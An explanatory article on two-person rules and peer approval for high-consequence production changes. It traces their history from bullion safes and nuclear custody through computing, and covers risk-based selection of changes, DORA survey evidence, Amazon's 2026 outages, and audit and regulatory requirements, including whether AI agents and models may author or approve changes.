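# Two-person rules and peer approval for high-consequence production changes

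## What a two-person rule is and where it came from

A two-person rule lets a dangerous action go ahead only when a second authorised person agrees to it. Banks use such rules for vaults, and armed forces use them for nuclear weapons. Many organisations now apply the same idea to their live computer systems, where one mistaken or dishonest command can delete a database or send money to a thief. Engineers often call this peer approval.

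A *production change* is any change to the code, configuration, infrastructure, data or payments of a live system that users or customers depend on. A shop assistant makes one by editing the price of a kettle on the shop's public website, but not by making the same edit on a private test copy. The *author* is whoever proposes the change, in this case the assistant. An author can also be an *agent*, an AI system that takes actions such as editing code or running commands. The *approver* is the second party who must agree before the change takes effect, such as a manager who has to confirm the price before customers see it.

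A *two-person rule* requires two people to agree to a single act, as when a village club's bank will pay a cheque only if both the treasurer and the chair have signed. *Separation of duties* means giving the steps of a sensitive process to different people, so that one person can't both commit and hide an error or fraud. In a cinema, for example, one employee sells tickets and another checks them at the door, so if a cashier pockets the money without printing a ticket, the customer can't get in. Banks tend to use "segregation of duties" for what soldiers call two-person control, as Pedersen (2017) notes in *Two-Person Control*, a history of the practice from Sandia National Laboratories, a US nuclear weapons laboratory. The distinction is still worth keeping, because the cashier and the ticket checker never approve anything the other does.

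*Independence* is the degree to which the second check fails on different cases from the first. If two sisters check the address on a wedding invitation against the same address book and the book is wrong, both will miss the error. If one of them phones the venue instead, she'll catch it. *Rubber-stamping* is approving a change without examining it well enough to find a fault.

### Gold, safe-deposit boxes and liability

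Pedersen presents evidence that the two-person rule is about a century older than the Cold War. Writers on security often trace the rule to the Cold War and its image of two officers turning launch keys, as does one researcher Pedersen quotes.

In 1855 the South-Eastern Railway Company carried gold worth £12,000 from London towards Paris, by train to the port of Folkestone and then by ship to Boulogne. The gold travelled in safes with two locks, each with its own key. Pedersen's account is inconsistent about who held the keys. He first reports, from an 1859 source, that the company gave both keys to each of three people, an agent in London, an agent in Folkestone and the ship's captain. Elsewhere he writes that one key stayed in London and the other in Folkestone, so that nobody could open a safe on the train. This was two-person control only if the keys were kept apart, because anyone with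 both could open a safe alone.

The locks did not prevent the theft. A company insider gave the thief a wax impression of the London key, and the thief took his own impression of the Folkestone key, which was kept in an unlocked cupboard. With copies of both, one man could open safes meant to require two people, because the locks required only two keys. Any computer system where one person can get hold of two accounts has the same weakness. A separate check exposed the theft. Railway crews had weighed the bullion in London, and officials weighed it again at Boulogne, where one firm's box was about forty pounds light and the other two were slightly heavy. The second weighing showed that gold was missing but not who had it. The culprit confessed sixteen months later, to get revenge on an accomplice.

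Lawsuits led American safe-deposit companies, which rented out locked boxes in their vaults, to the two-person rule. In 1878, after somebody entered the vault of the Safe Deposit Company of Pittsburgh and opened a customer's safe with a key, the Supreme Court of Pennsylvania found that the company had failed to take ordinary care. In September 1904 a committee of the American Bankers' Association reported on what such cases meant for the association's members. It complained of attendants "taking out and replacing boxes, handling both keys", sometimes with the customer out of sight, and blamed this on staff courtesy or customer laziness. It recommended that a company never keep a key to a box after renting it, that two people be present whenever the vault was opened or closed, and that attendants put boxes back only in front of the renter.

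The committee's main worry was liability. If a customer claimed that jewels had vanished from a box, the company wanted to show that none of its employees could have opened it alone. The rule was useful even when nobody was stealing, because it produced evidence and protected honest attendants from accusations they couldn't otherwise answer. By 1914 the National Safe Deposit Company was telling the courts that opening a box took "the joint act of the customer and the Company".

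### Nuclear custody

Pedersen suspects that other industries copied the banks, but he found no documents on the rule's spread between 1914 and 1962. His earliest evidence of the rule for nuclear weapons is a presidential order of June 1962, though other sources date it a few years earlier. Fred Iklé, who studied the problem at RAND, then an Air Force think tank, recalls in *We Were Lucky After Hiroshima* that American nuclear weapons had no safety locks until 1957 and that a single airman might sometimes have had access to one. He recommended that two people always be in charge of critical controls, and in *On the Risk of an Accidental or Unauthorized Nuclear Detonation* (1958) he proposed coded locks for the weapons. According to the encyclopedia entry *Nuclear War, Prevention of Accidental*, the United States adopted a "two-man rule" in the late 1950s that required two people to act simultaneously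 to fire any nuclear weapon.

President Kennedy's order of June 1962 concerned permissive action links, coded locks that keep a weapon inoperable until somebody enters the right number. He wanted them on all the nuclear weapons that the United States had placed, or would place, with NATO commands. The order often appears in histories of the two-person rule, but the text of the White House's *Permissive Links for Nuclear Weapons in NATO* (1962) supports a narrower reading. Jerome Wiesner, Kennedy's science adviser, listed four things that such a lock might achieve:

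1. stop "an individual psychotic";
2. meet the legal and political requirements of US control;
3. prevent unauthorised use by American or allied forces under high tension or in combat;
4. make a weapon useless to a group or foreign power that seized it.

Wiesner told Kennedy that protection against the lone psychotic already existed, at least in part, which is consistent with a two-man rule already being in force. He also noted that a single person, the American custodial officer, could hold the combination if circumstances required. Bellovin (2004), a computer scientist who has studied permissive action links, says their original purpose was control over allies. A permissive action link therefore enforces permission from higher command. Whether it also requires a second person depends on how many people share the code.

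Some crews split a lock's code between two people. Pedersen cites a 1973 Sandia report on this "split-knowledge" method, in which one man set half of the code and another man set the other half. On one lock with a five-part combination, each man kept two parts to himself, and both could see the middle number. In missile silos, the placement of the switches was part of the safeguard. A Titan II missile would launch only if the crew turned two keys at the same time, and the switches were too far apart for one person to work both, as Wellerstein (2018) describes in *Two-man rule*. Submarines had no permissive action links as late as 1987. The Navy relied on involving many people in a launch: the whole crew heard that an order had come in, and sailors with no part in the launch sequence held the keys until two teams of officers had verified it.

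All of these arrangements make sure that a second person is there. The US Air Force has gone further and spelled out what that person has to be capable of. It marks out *no-lone zones*, areas where at least two authorised people must be present during any task. Under the U.S. Air Force's *Nuclear Surety Tamper Control and Detection Programs* (2013), each member of the pair must:

1. hold certification under the Personnel Reliability Program, which screens for trustworthiness and mental stability;
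2. know the nuclear surety requirements of the task ("surety" is the military's word for safety and control together);
3. be able to promptly detect an incorrect act or unauthorised procedure;
4. have completed nuclear surety training;
5. have been designated to perform that task.

The U.S. Air Force's 1993 edition had the same five conditions. Pedersen considers the ability to detect an incorrect act a later development because he didn't find it in a 1979 Navy-sponsored report that also required a two-man rule.

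That third condition makes the second person a check as well as a witness. Let *d* be the chance that she recognises a wrong act in time, and *s* the chance that she then stops it. The pair blocks the act with probability *d* × *s*. If she can't tell sabotage from routine maintenance, *d* is near zero and the pair will almost never block the act, however brave or honest she is. She can still say afterwards who was in the room, which may deter a thief who fears arrest, but it won't deter someone who doesn't expect to be around afterwards or stop a technician who mistakenly believes he is following the procedure. The Air Force addresses *s* separately, by ordering team members to take "immediate, positive steps" to stop a wrong procedure.

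The remaining clauses prevent teams from having two people only on paper. An unqualified person may enter a no-lone zone for a specific task only when escorted by a full two-person team. Two people with only interim certification can't make a team, and the guard who controls entry can't team up with someone inside. The people who store and account for the tamper-evident seals can't also install them, which is separation of duties rather than a two-person rule. A violation occurs as soon as a lone person has the opportunity to tamper, whether or not they do. An organisation that reports breaches only after damage occurs will learn very little about how well its rule is working.

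### Malice, error and coercion

The Air Force's phrase "incorrect act or unauthorized procedure" combines the aims of stopping an insider who means harm and catching an honest mistake. It's easy to build a control that doesn't do both, though people tend to assume that adding a second person is enough.

The cockpit rule that followed the Germanwings crash is a good example. In March 2015 the co-pilot Andreas Lubitz waited until the captain left for the toilet, locked the door and flew an Airbus into the French Alps. Within days Canada ordered airlines to keep two people in the cockpit at all times. The US regulator required the same, and the European regulator recommended it. When one pilot steps out, a flight attendant can step in. *d* is decent for malice, because the attendant can open the door or raise the alarm if the remaining pilot locks out the captain. It is close to zero for error,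 because an attendant who can't fly has no way of noticing that the pilot has entered the wrong altitude.

European pilots argued that the rule could make malicious acts easier, since it let people into the cockpit who might have passed less stringent background checks than the pilots. In a survey by the European regulator, a significant number of pilots said the rule introduced more risks than it removed. Pilots made up 86 percent of the respondents, so the survey is good evidence of the profession's opinion but not of how many crashes the rule would cause or prevent. By the end of 2016 the regulator was proposing to let each airline decide.

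A control can also catch mistakes but fail to stop deliberate misuse. Close friendship may make two engineers excellent at catching each other's typing errors, but also willing to approve each other's changes without looking at them when asked.

Attackers can also defeat a two-person rule by coercing both key-holders at once. On 26 November 1983 six armed men entered the Brink's-Mat warehouse near Heathrow Airport, where two guards held keys to the vault and each knew only part of the combination. The robbers, who had learned from an employee which two guards to target, poured liquid accelerant over both of them, got the vault open and left with three tons of gold. In December 2004 a gang took hostage the families of two officials who held keys to the vault of the Northern Bank in Belfast. The officials went to work as usual the next day, waited until their colleagues had gone home, and let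 the gang in to take £26.5 million.

Under a two-person rule, an attacker needs the cooperation of two people instead of one. This helps a great deal when the two are likely to fail separately, for instance because a thief would have to find two corruptible guards. Violence against both at once makes them fail together, much as the wrong address book did with the two sisters. In both robberies, the hard part was learning who the key-holders were. After that, the robbers needed little more than some extra men to defeat the rule. Pedersen looked for historical practices that protect key-holders from this sort of coercion and found only a long tradition of hiring honest people, which is no defence when a gang is holding an honest man's family.

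### The idea reaches computing

Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder applied the rule to computer systems in their 1975 paper *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, whose design principles security engineers still use. Under the heading "separation of privilege", they argued that a protection mechanism that needs two keys is more robust and flexible than one that needs a single key. Once the mechanism is locked, its owner can give the keys to different programs, organisations or people, so that no single accident, deception or breach of trust is enough to open it. Their examples were bank safe-deposit boxes and the firing of nuclear weapons.

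In 1979 the cryptographer Adi Shamir generalised the split code. His method divides a secret into *n* shares so that any *k* of them recover it and any *k* − 1 reveal nothing. For *k* = 2, the secret can be the height at which a straight line crosses the vertical axis, with each person given one point on the line. Any two points determine the line and therefore the secret, but a single point is compatible with every possible crossing. This is more secure than giving each person half of a combination, which leaves only the other half to guess. Losing one share also needn't lock everyone out. A requirement of this kind, for *M* approvals out of *N* people entitled to give them, is called a *quorum*.

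David Clark and David Wilson described a commercial version of the rule in 1987, in *A Comparison of Commercial and Military Computer Security Policies*. Military computer security at the time was mostly about who may read a secret. They argued that businesses care more about who may alter a record, because fraud and error both make the books inaccurate. They proposed that users change important data only through certified programs that keep the records consistent, and that companies separate duties among those users. A purchase, for example, involves placing the order, recording the delivery, recording the invoice and authorising the payment. Someone who controls all four steps can pay a friend for goods that never arrive. Clark and Wilson also applied this separation to the software, so a person who creates or certifies one of these programs may not run it. They suggested choosing at random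 who performs a sensitive step, so that would-be conspirators can't count on being paired.

System administrators were harder to fit into this scheme because their job requires power over everything. In 2008 Terry Childs, a network administrator for San Francisco, was the only person with the passwords to the city's network. He refused to hand them over even after his arrest, though he eventually gave them to the mayor in person. Pedersen describes an experimental answer by Shaya Potter, Steven Bellovin and Jason Nieh called ISE-T, for "I See Everything Twice". Two administrators work on identical copies of the machine, and a change goes through only if both have made it. This is stricter than approval because both have to do the work. When the researchers asked test users to plant a back door, each picked a different kind or put it in a different place, so the system caught them all. But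 those users weren't cooperating. Two administrators who agreed on a back door beforehand would get it through, and two honest ones who followed the same faulty instructions would get the same error through.

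## Deciding which changes need a second person

Having two administrators do every job in parallel, as in ISE-T, roughly doubles the labour. Approval takes less labour, but most changes can't do enough damage to justify the approver's time. An organisation has to pick out the few that can before anyone knows whether a particular change is wrong.

### Sorting changes by the damage they could do

The sorting should start from the worst plausible version of a change, because the author usually has only the intended version in mind. Someone who deletes an old backup believes that nobody needs it, and what matters is the damage if that belief is false. Four questions settle most cases:

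1. Reversibility: can somebody put the system back as it was, and what would stay lost?
2. Blast radius, meaning how much the change can damage if it is wrong: does it affect one page, or every customer?
3. Speed of harm: how soon after the change does serious damage begin?
4. Could an automatic test catch the fault before the change goes live?

The team should first ask whether a test would reliably catch a fault in the change. If so, they should write the test and let the change through without waiting for approval, since a test works as well on the four-hundredth change as on the first. If not, and a fault could cause large, irreversible damage, the change needs a second person.

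The remaining faults can be undone. If the team can notice and undo a bad change before it does serious damage, the team can recover by itself. If that would take too long and the blast radius is large, the change needs a second person. Changes that nobody has classified yet should also get one.

The table applies this to five examples. A schema migration changes how a database organises its records, here by removing a column. A backup vault holds the copies a company would use to recover lost data. A configuration push sends new settings to machines, here to the whole network at once.

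| Change | Can somebody undo it? | Blast radius | Speed of harm | Would a test catch the fault? | Second person? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text edit on a help page | Yes, in seconds | Readers of one page | Slow | Broken links yes, false statements no | No |
| Schema migration | Only from a backup, losing newer entries | Every feature that uses the column | Minutes, or months for a yearly report | Partly, by a rehearsal on a copy | Yes, if it destroys data |
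| Deleting a backup vault | No | The whole company, if the live data fails | None until somebody needs the backup | No | Yes |
| Network-wide configuration push | Usually, unless it locks out the engineers | Everyone on the network | Seconds | Partly | Yes |
| Permission grant | The grant yes, its use no | Whatever the permission allows | Whenever the holder acts | It can flag broad grants but can't judge need | If it allows an act that needs one |

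The backup vault shows why speed alone is misleading. *U* is infinite, and although *T* may be months, *D* is at least as long because nobody looks at a backup until the live data is gone.

A permission grant should rank as high as the most dangerous act it allows, even though the grant does no damage by itself. Otherwise, an engineer who can't delete a vault alone could grant a second account the right to approve the deletion, then approve it from that account.

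Whether a change needs a second person has to depend on what it affects, because even a small edit can be costly. Changing a kettle's price from £30 to £3 alters no more text than fixing a spelling mistake, but the shop may sell all its kettles at the wrong price before anyone notices.

A team can often redesign a dangerous change so that less of it needs approval. If a vault waits fourteen days between a deletion request and the deletion, someone has time to object. Engineers can send new settings to one percent of the machines first. They can also split a database migration, adding the new column and copying the data now and removing the old column a few weeks later, so that only the removal needs a second person.

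Authors shouldn't decide whether their own changes need a second person. A dishonest author will label everything low-risk, and an honest one in a hurry may do much the same. It's safer to decide by facts the author can't choose, such as the system, the command or the amount of money.

### What a review is worth

Let *p* be the chance that a change causes a loss, *L* the size of that loss, and *c* the share of harmful changes that a reviewer catches. The review is worth *p* × *L* × *c*. For example, if a change has a 1-in-2,000 chance of losing $5 million, its expected loss is $2,500, and a review that catches half of harmful changes is worth $1,250. If the possible loss is $2,000 at the same odds, the review is worth 50 cents.

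If an engineer's time costs $100 an hour, a fifteen-minute review costs $25. If the review has a 1 in 4,000 chance of preventing a loss, it pays for itself only when that loss would exceed $100,000.

Suppose a team makes 400 changes a month. Reviewing them all takes 100 hours, while reviewing the 20 most dangerous takes 5. If those 20 could each lose $5 million and the other 380 could each lose $2,000, reviewing everything costs $10,000 and prevents an expected $25,190 of losses. Reviewing only the 20 most dangerous costs $500 and prevents $25,000 of those losses, so reviewing the other 380 means spending $9,500 to prevent an expected $190.

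The blanket rule looks even worse if reviewers tire. Suppose they catch only a fifth of the faults when they have 400 changes to read. The rule then costs $10,000 and prevents about $10,000 of losses. On the changes that matter, it prevents $15,000 less in losses than if the team had reviewed fewer changes.

The number of changes to review has also been growing. Spotify's monthly merged changes more than doubled as its engineers adopted AI tools, and the company reviewed its quality controls in response, according to InfoQ's *Spotify More Than Doubled Monthly Code Changes as AI Accelerated Development* (2026). If the example team's changes doubled, review would take 200 hours a month, more than one person's full-time job.

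Nobody knows *p* to within a factor of two, and often not to within ten, but a rough estimate can still separate the two reviews in the example because they differ in value by a factor of 2,500. Malice is a worse problem, because a thief will look for the kind of change that nobody reviews, and the accident rate doesn't predict that. For theft and sabotage, the choice of which changes need a second person should depend on how much one person could take or destroy through the unreviewed route, not on *p*.

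### The survey evidence

The best-known evidence on approvals comes from DORA (DevOps Research and Assessment), a research group now at Google Cloud that surveys people who build and run software. DORA ranks teams from low to elite on four measures: how often they release, how long a finished change takes to reach users, how quickly they recover from failures, and their *change failure rate*, the share of changes that degrade the service or need repair.

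Three of its researchers, Nicole Forsgren, Jez Humble and Gene Kim, used the 2014 to 2017 surveys for their 2018 book *Accelerate*. They compared four arrangements, listed in Yong's reading notes: approval for every production change, approval only for high-risk changes, peer review alone, and no approval process. Teams with peer review alone or no approval process performed best (Warne 2019, *Book review*). Approval by outsiders, such as a manager or a *change advisory board* (a committee that passes or refuses changes), was associated with slower delivery and recovery. It had no correlation with the change failure rate, according to a passage from the book quoted in Octopus Deploy's *Change Advisory Boards Don't Work*.

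Requiring approval only for high-risk changes had no correlation with delivery performance, so this result doesn't support sorting changes by risk. But the measure covers all of a team's changes, so an extra check on 20 out of 400 would hardly affect it.

DORA surveyed nearly 1,900 people for its 2018 *Accelerate* report. Low performers reported a change failure rate of 46–60 percent, while every other main group reported 0–15 percent. DORA also identified a cautious five percent of teams, which it called "misguided performers". They released every one to six months to leave time for checks. Their failure rate was 16–30 percent, lower than the low performers', but they typically took one to six months to recover from a failure, longer than any other group.

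A year later, DORA's *Accelerate* (2019) found that respondents whose organisations required an outside board or senior manager to approve significant changes were 2.6 times as likely to be low performers. It found no evidence that formal approval was associated with fewer failed changes. It did find support for the idea that more approvals could cause failures by slowing the process, which leads teams to release larger batches less often. If forty changes go live together and the site breaks, any of them could be the cause. Respondents who clearly understood how to get a change approved were 1.8 times as likely to be elite performers.

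In one sentence, the 2019 report describes heavyweight approval as "negatively correlated with change failure rates" in earlier research, which taken literally means that heavyweight approval went with fewer failures. The wording is probably a mistake, since it contradicts both the book and the next paragraph of the report.

These surveys can't show that approval boards cause poor performance. DORA questioned people at a single point in time, recruited them through mailing lists, social media and word of mouth, and used a model based on correlations. Organisations often add approvals after bad releases, as DORA observes, so failures may lead to boards. The 2.6 figure is also partly circular, because two of the four measures that define a low performer are about speed, and a board that meets once a week will slow a team down however good its judgement is. Puppet's *2020 State of DevOps Report*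 also linked less manual approval to more effective change management, but the same firms had more automated testing.

The failure measure is too coarse to show whether a second person prevents rare disasters. In 2019 the lowest answer a team could choose was "0%-15%", so a team with 2 percent of its changes failing gave the same answer as one with 14 percent failing. The measure also counts a broken link and a lost database as one failure each, so a second person who stopped one disaster every few years would have no visible effect on it.

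The surveys show that sending every significant change to outsiders for approval slows delivery and has no measured benefit for stability. Change boards may also reject very few changes. Team Topologies' *When DORA metrics meet governance in banking* quotes a review of firms in 2019 in which boards approved over 90 percent of major changes, and some rejected none. That is consistent with rubber-stamping, though teams may also have withdrawn weak proposals before the meeting.

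DORA's more recent reports are mostly about AI. DeBellis, Storer and colleagues (2025) surveyed nearly 5,000 people for the *DORA 2025 State of AI-assisted Software Development Report* and concluded that AI amplifies whatever an organisation already does well or badly. DORA's lead, Harvey (2025), writes in *DORA 2025* that AI increased the amount of software teams delivered but often reduced stability. He told TechTarget that the year's gains were "not a huge improvement". According to Kodus' *The ROI of AI in Software Development Runs Through Code Review* (2026), DORA's May 2026 report on the financial return from AI describes a "verification tax", the extra effort of checking AI-written code.

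DORA still relies on the 2019 survey for its advice on approvals. It recommends peer review backed by automated tests, with extra scrutiny for changes that analysis flags as high-risk. It also lists treating all changes equally as a common mistake, because reviewers then can't concentrate on the changes that need closer review.

### Amazon's outages of March 2026

Amazon's online shop failed repeatedly in the first week of March 2026, and the company responded by classifying its systems. On 2 March the checkout showed customers the wrong delivery times. The fault led to about 1.6 million errors and 120,000 lost orders, and Amazon's AI assistant Q was one of the triggers, according to NDTV, which drew on Business Insider's account of internal documents.

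The outage of 5 March was far worse. For nearly six hours customers couldn't pay, see prices or open their accounts. According to *Proceed with caution* (Rogelberg, 2026), more than 22,000 people reported problems to the outage tracker Downdetector. NDTV puts the loss at 6.3 million orders, over fifty times the figure for 2 March. Amazon publicly blamed "a software code deployment". NDTV reports that, according to the internal documents, somebody had deployed a production change without using a formal documentation and approval process, so the control existed but a change could reach customers without it.

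Dave Treadwell, the senior vice-president in charge of the shop's technology, then announced a 90-day "code safety reset" for about 335 "Tier-1" systems, which can directly affect customers. Engineers had to get two people to review their work before making a change, record the change in an internal approval tool, and use an automated system that applied Amazon's central reliability rules. Treadwell called this "controlled friction" and promised more durable safeguards later.

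In the invented example above, the second reviewer adds less than the first. If each catches half of the faults independently, the second stops a quarter of the original faults, which is worth $625 on the $5 million change. The second review costs an extra $25, so it is worth paying for once the possible loss passes $200,000, a small amount for a shop that can lose millions of orders in an afternoon. If both reviewers tend to miss the same faults, the second is worth less.

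Sorting by system prevents authors from arguing a change into a lower category, but it is crude. It requires two reviewers for a spelling correction on the checkout page but not for a dangerous change to a system outside the 335.

Whether Amazon also singled out AI users is disputed. The Financial Times' *Amazon holds engineering meeting following AI-related outages* quoted a briefing note that described a "trend of incidents" involving "Gen-AI assisted changes", among other factors. According to the newspaper, Treadwell wrote in the note that junior and mid-level engineers would need more senior engineers to sign off any AI-assisted change. The Decoder's *Amazon makes senior engineers the human filter for AI-generated code* points out that Amazon had always had ordinary code review, so the new part would have been a rule specifically for AI output. According to Roytburg's *Amazon puts humans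 further back in the loop* (2026), the Financial Times also saw two versions of a document for the meeting, and the later one no longer mentioned AI-assisted changes.

Amazon denied reports of a new approval requirement for engineers who use AI tools. It said that none of the incidents involved AI-written code and that only one involved AI at all, when an engineer followed bad advice that an AI tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki.

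The denial is compatible with the reset, because a rule about critical systems applies to everyone who changes them, whether or not they use AI. It is harder to reconcile with the sign-off that the Financial Times reported. Treadwell's note may have described a plan that Amazon dropped, but that is a guess.

The wiki incident is a good argument for choosing which changes need a second person by the damage they could do instead of the tool used to make them. If Amazon's account is right, a person made the mistake after reading an AI tool's advice, so a reviewer looking for AI-written code would have found none. A rule based on the system being changed would still have applied. Amazon's cloud division had already adopted such a rule after a December 2025 outage involving its Kiro coding tool, making peer review mandatory for production access.

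## What auditors and regulators require

Amazon wrote its own approval rules after its outages, but other organisations have them because an auditor or regulator expects them. Engineers there can easily assume that the law requires a colleague to review every change, though most of the regulations and audit standards require less. Anyone designing a rule should know which parts are only custom, because a company is free to replace those with something better.

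### Sarbanes-Oxley and the accounts

Section 404 of the US Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 requires the managers of listed companies to report each year on their *internal control over financial reporting*, and requires many of those companies to have an outside auditor attest to the managers' assessment. It doesn't mention code review. The PCAOB, the board that supervises US auditors, sets the standard for these attestations.

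The PCAOB's current standard for auditing internal control over financial reporting is *AS 2201*. An amendment that takes effect on 15 December 2026 changes the paragraph on planning and adds a new paragraph, but leaves the rules on testing controls unchanged. The board defines internal control over financial reporting as a process that gives reasonable assurance that the accounts are reliable. This includes keeping accurate records, spending money only with authorisation, and preventing or promptly detecting any theft large enough to distort the accounts.

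Many controls now run in software. For example, a company's payment program might block any invoice that doesn't match an order. An auditor can test this control in March by submitting a false invoice, but that test doesn't show that the control worked in April if a programmer could have removed it in between. The auditor therefore also needs evidence about *IT general controls*, which cover program changes, access to programs, and computer operations. If those controls work and the auditor verifies that nobody has altered the invoice check, AS 2201 allows the auditor to rely on an earlier test without repeating it.

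Companies must control code changes, but they choose how to do it. They usually have a second person approve each change, though AS 2201 does not require a colleague to read the code. An auditor will still look for some separation of duties, because a programmer who can change the payment program alone could pay himself.

Under Sarbanes-Oxley, auditors can ignore controls whose failure couldn't plausibly lead to a *material misstatement*, an error in the accounts big enough to matter to investors. These audits therefore consider only the damage a change could do to the accounts. If one engineer at a photo-storage company could delete every customer's pictures without approval, the company's control over financial reporting might still be effective.

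### Card payments

Businesses that store, process or transmit card details must follow the *Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard* (PCI DSS, 2024), published by PCI SSC, the council that the card companies set up to write security rules. The council classed none of the revisions in the current version, 4.0.1, as a new or modified requirement, according to its *PCI DSS v4.0 to v4.0.1 Summary of Changes*. It was still working from this version in July 2026, when it announced a mapping to a US cybersecurity framework on the blog that carries its *The AI Exchange*.

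Requirement 6.2.3.1 is the closest to peer review. If people review custom code by hand, the reviewer must know secure coding and review techniques and cannot be the code's author, and management must approve the code before release. Anyone with formal accountability for releases who neither wrote nor reviewed the code counts as management, so manual review normally takes three people. A company can avoid this by using only automated review, because 6.2.3 allows manual review, automated review or both, and 6.2.3.1 applies only to manual review.

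Changes still need approval when code review is automated. Under 6.5.1, every change to a production system needs a documented reason, a record of its security impact, approval by "authorized parties", testing, and a way to return to a secure state if it fails. It doesn't explicitly require the approver to be someone other than the author. That separation comes from 6.5.4, which requires companies to divide roles between production and pre-production systems so that only reviewed and approved changes go live. Companies usually meet these requirements with tickets and approval buttons.

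PCI DSS requirement 6.5.1 covers every change, so a company can't exempt even a harmless spelling correction on its checkout page. But it can keep its help pages on separate systems that never touch card data, so that fewer of its changes fall under the standard.

### Service providers, federal agencies and European banks

SOC 2 is a type of report that accountants write about a service provider's controls, usually because customers ask for one. The criteria come from the AICPA, the professional body for American accountants. *SOC 2 Academy* (Kirkpatrick, 2019) quotes criterion CC8.1 in full: the company "authorizes, designs, develops or acquires, configures, documents, tests, approves, and implements changes" to meet its objectives. The criterion doesn't mention code review or a second person.

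In 2022 the AICPA added two points of focus on change management, according to EY's *AICPA revises guidance on applying its Trust Services Criteria* (2022). Wolf & Company's *Key Updates to Trust Services Criteria for SOC 2 Reports* lists separation of duties among the revisions, so that nobody can approve or test their own work. It calls the revised points "new control requirements", but points of focus are aids to applying a criterion, and a company can meet CC8.1 without matching each one. A company that lets people approve their own changes will still have to convince its auditor that another control serves the same purpose. The 2022 text still seems to be current, since Open Security Architecture's *SOC 2 Trust Services Criteria* relies on it and includes a check dated November 2026.

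The main catalogue of controls for US federal systems is SP 800-53, *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations*, published by NIST, the US standards institute. Release 5.2.0, announced in August 2025, focused on software updates and patches (NIST, 2025). Control AC-5 requires an organisation to identify the duties it needs to separate and set access rights to match. It is in the baselines for moderate- and high-impact systems (STIG Viewer, *NIST 800-53 Rev 5*). The discussion in Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *NIST 800-53 AC-5* adds that staff who administer access shouldn't also administer audits.

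NIST also has a two-person rule. According to the text of AC-3(2) reproduced in myctrl.tools' *AC-3(2) Dual Authorization*, certain commands need approval from two authorised individuals. Each organisation chooses which commands the rule covers, so an agency could comply with a very short list. NIST suggests rotating the approvers to make collusion harder, and warns organisations to consider emergencies that need an immediate response. A related control in *CM-5 Access Restrictions for Change* applies dual authorisation to system changes. Both people must have the skill to tell whether a change correctly implements the approved one, much as the Air Force requires of its no-lone-zone teams.

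European financial firms have a more explicit duty. In March 2024 the European Commission adopted technical standards, Delegated Regulation 2024/1774, under the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (also abbreviated DORA). Article 17 requires the functions that approve changes to be independent of those that request and implement them. It covers all changes to software, hardware and security settings, though firms may approve emergency changes afterwards.

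It's unclear whether two engineers on the same team are separate "functions". They can approve each other's work if a function is a role, but if it's a department, a bank would need the kind of outside approval that the DORA surveys linked to slower delivery and no measurable gain in stability. Article 16 also requires source code reviews, but defines them as covering static testing (examining code without running it) and dynamic testing (examining it while it runs), both of which software can do.

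### How an auditor tests approvals

Suppose a listed company made 1,200 changes to its payment program last year and its rule is that a second person approves each one. An auditor might test the rule like this:

1. Take the full list of deployed changes from the deployment system, and check that nobody has left any out.
2. Draw a random sample of, say, 25.
3. Match each one to a ticket giving the reason, an approval, and a deployment record.
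4. Check that the approval came before the deployment and covers the version that went live.
5. Check that the author and approver are different people, and that the approver had the authority to approve.

Auditors have to draw their sample from a list of deployments, because a sample drawn from tickets will miss any change deployed without one. Amazon's outage of 5 March 2026 involved such a change. PCI SSC also tells assessors to start with recent changes and trace them back to the documentation.

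A sample of 25 will probably catch a common lapse but miss a rare one. If 5 percent of the changes had no approval, the chance of catching at least one is 1 − 0.95²⁵, or 72 percent. If 1 percent had none, it falls to 22 percent. A single fraudulent change among the 1,200 has about a 2 percent chance of being in the sample. Matching records is mechanical, so the company can check all 1,200 with a script and investigate every exception. One exception doesn't necessarily mean the company will fail the audit, since under AS 2201 a control can be effective without working perfectly every time.

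Suppose an auditor samples a 600-line change that Ravi wrote. Mei's approval was recorded at 14:02, and the change went live at 14:10. The change passes the test, even if Mei opened it at 14:01 and approved it without scrolling down. The test proves that an approval exists, but not that anyone reviewed the change or even that two people were involved, since Ravi may have Mei's password.

The PCAOB's AS 2201 ranks the evidence for a control from weakest to strongest: asking people, watching them, inspecting documents, and re-performing the control. Matching tickets to approvals is inspection, so auditors could get stronger evidence by re-performing the control, which would require a qualified person to review the 25 changes afresh. But if all 25 are sound, this wouldn't show whether the approver was careful, because a careless one would have approved them too. Some organisations therefore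 plant faults on purpose to test approvers. Under AS 2201, auditors also can't infer that a control works from the absence of misstatements.

### When there are only three people

Small companies can struggle to separate roles, and the rule-makers allow for this. The PCAOB tells auditors to judge whether a small company's alternative controls are effective. The EU's simplified regime for some smaller financial firms requires them to record, test and approve changes, but does not explicitly require the approvers to be independent. PCI SSC lets people with several roles meet requirement 6.5.4 through extra procedures that provide accountability, such as giving a developer a separate account for each role and only ordinary user access to production. It also lets outsiders do manual code reviews, so a small company can hire a reviewer.

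A substitute of this kind is a *compensating control*. For most changes, a three-person company could combine three:

- Automated gates stop any change that fails its tests or a security scan, and the author can't switch them off.
- The deployment system logs every change, and sends the log somewhere the author can't edit it.
- The other programmer reads the change within a working day, and once a week the founder checks that every deployment in the log has a review.

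A review after the change is live may deter a dishonest author, but changes the company can't undo still need approval beforehand. The founder can't judge a database migration, but she can help with some of these changes by phoning a supplier to confirm new bank details or asking why anyone wants to delete the only backup.

Compensating controls also have to be precise enough to catch a material error. Suppose a £20,000 error would be material, and the founder compares recorded sales with bank deposits each month and investigates any gap over £1,000. She would catch a fault that loses £5,000 a month. She would miss a programmer who steals £300 a month, but that comes to only £3,600 a year, so the check may still satisfy an auditor.

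### Agents as authors, models as approvers

Most of these texts predate agents that could write and deploy code, and their wording differs on whether an approver must be human.

| Requirement | Who approves or reviews | Could a model do it, on the wording alone? |
|---|---|---|
| PCAOB, AS 2201 | "Persons" with authority and competence | Only as an automated control |
| PCI SSC, 6.2.3 | Manual or automated review | Yes |
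| PCI SSC, 6.2.3.1 | "Individuals other than the originating code author", then management | No |
| PCI SSC, 6.5.1 | "Authorized parties" | Unclear |
| SOC 2, CC8.1 | The company | Unclear |
| NIST, AC-5 | "Different individuals or roles" | Perhaps, as a role |
| NIST, AC-3(2) | "Two authorized individuals" | No |
| European Commission, Article 17 | Independent "functions" | Unclear |

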